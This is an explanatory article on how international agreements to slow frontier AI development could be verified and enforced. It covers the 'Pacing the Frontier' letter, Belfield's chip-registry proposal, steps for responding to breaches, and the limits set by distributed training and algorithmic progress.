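Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that a small group of engineers is building technology of this kind. A blogger who signs as David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that none of it was ready to deploy by December 2026. He concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips only run approved models from checking that training stays within a limit. The second is probably harder,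 and the sample promise requires it because training would continue.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help get such tools built. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

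The letter warns that automated research could improve AI faster than people can understand or control it. It calls on the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that none of the companies wants to slow down alone, so they want a neutral body to confirm that their rivals are slowing down too.

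Counts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, complained that the wording played down the danger. The letter's vague wording probably helped it win signatures, but it gives the US government no deadline and no particular tool to fund. One signatory at OpenAI pointed out that companies coordinating a slowdown could face antitrust problems, which only governments can fix.

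### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield would build his agreement, which makes access to advanced chips depend on compliance, in four phases.

1. Each chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check at random. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
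3. Members require new chips to have security features. These could verify location, limit how many chips work together, or stop a chip that no longer has permission to run.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that don't meet the standards of the international agency that checks compliance.

The early phases are useful even if the later ones never happen, since a chip registry would also help enforce today's export controls. Random audits are suitable because a frontier training run needs so many chips that auditors don't have to find every missing one.

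Governments would find remote shutdown much harder to accept. The IAEA can't switch off a country's reactors, and few governments would let hospitals and banks run on chips that a foreign power could disable. Belfield suggests that several parties could share control over whether a large training run starts. This would reduce the risk of one government abusing the power, but nobody has built a prototype.

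### Responding to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave the response open. Belfield would halt training runs that break the rules and punish those responsible according to their culpability. Al Ramiah and colleagues add fines and the seizure of illicit chips. Combined with the practice of nuclear inspectors, these ideas suggest a sequence:

1. The agency asks the government to explain a discrepancy, such as missing chips or an unexplained site.
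2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors visit at short notice and re-run part of the training.
3. If the government refuses, the refusal is itself a violation, a rule that Baker and colleagues take from nuclear non-proliferation.
4. If a developer has broken the promise, its government halts the run and imposes a penalty. A company that underestimated the size of a run and reported it late might pay a fine, while one that deceived inspectors might lose its chips.
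5. If the government took part or won't act, other members stop selling it advanced chips until it complies.

Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government can't use an accusation to stop a rival's work.

The timetable for enforcement may matter more than the penalties. If the agency allowed 30 days for an answer, 30 for an inspection and 30 for a vote, a 100-day training run would be almost finished. Once it is finished, the developer can copy the weights, and a ban on new chips won't affect the ones it already has. Governments could agree in advance to suspend a run while inspectors investigate. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 29,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $20 million, which the agency could repay to a developer it had wrongly suspected.

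### Whether verification can be good enough

Arms control has never required inspectors to catch every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, described verification as effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The RAND paper conditionally supports Baker's earlier optimism that AI verification could match nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to evade the chip and sensor methods until much more research is done.

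Some sceptics think AI is the wrong thing to try to control. Mueller, cited by Ansari, regards it as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible, because the work is secret, the technology has many users and it spreads quickly. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic see value in being able to slow down, but expect verification to be harder than in traditional arms control.

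Kozyulin's objection is strong against an agreement about how people use AI but weaker against the sample promise, which concerns a few companies with very large sites. For example, inspectors may be able to establish that a developer trained an open-weight model, but they can't track the copies once the developer publishes the weights. Gomes adds that small downloadable models fall below compute thresholds, and that restricting access can push people towards services nobody supervises. An agreement that covered dangerous uses of open models would therefore have to require testing before release.

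Distributed training has not yet made compliance impossible to check. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. One such model, INTELLECT-1, took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the sample threshold. If the method reaches frontier scale, satellites will be much less useful and the agreement will depend more heavily on the chip registry.

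Better algorithms are the more serious threat. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute language models need for a given ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year. If that rate held for four years, developers could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by running about 360 H100s for 100 days, far too few chips for satellites to find. Ansari expects the most important reporting hardware to take six to eight years or more. By then, inspectors might be able to verify the largest runs very well but miss some smaller runs that could produce models as capable as those that worry governments today.
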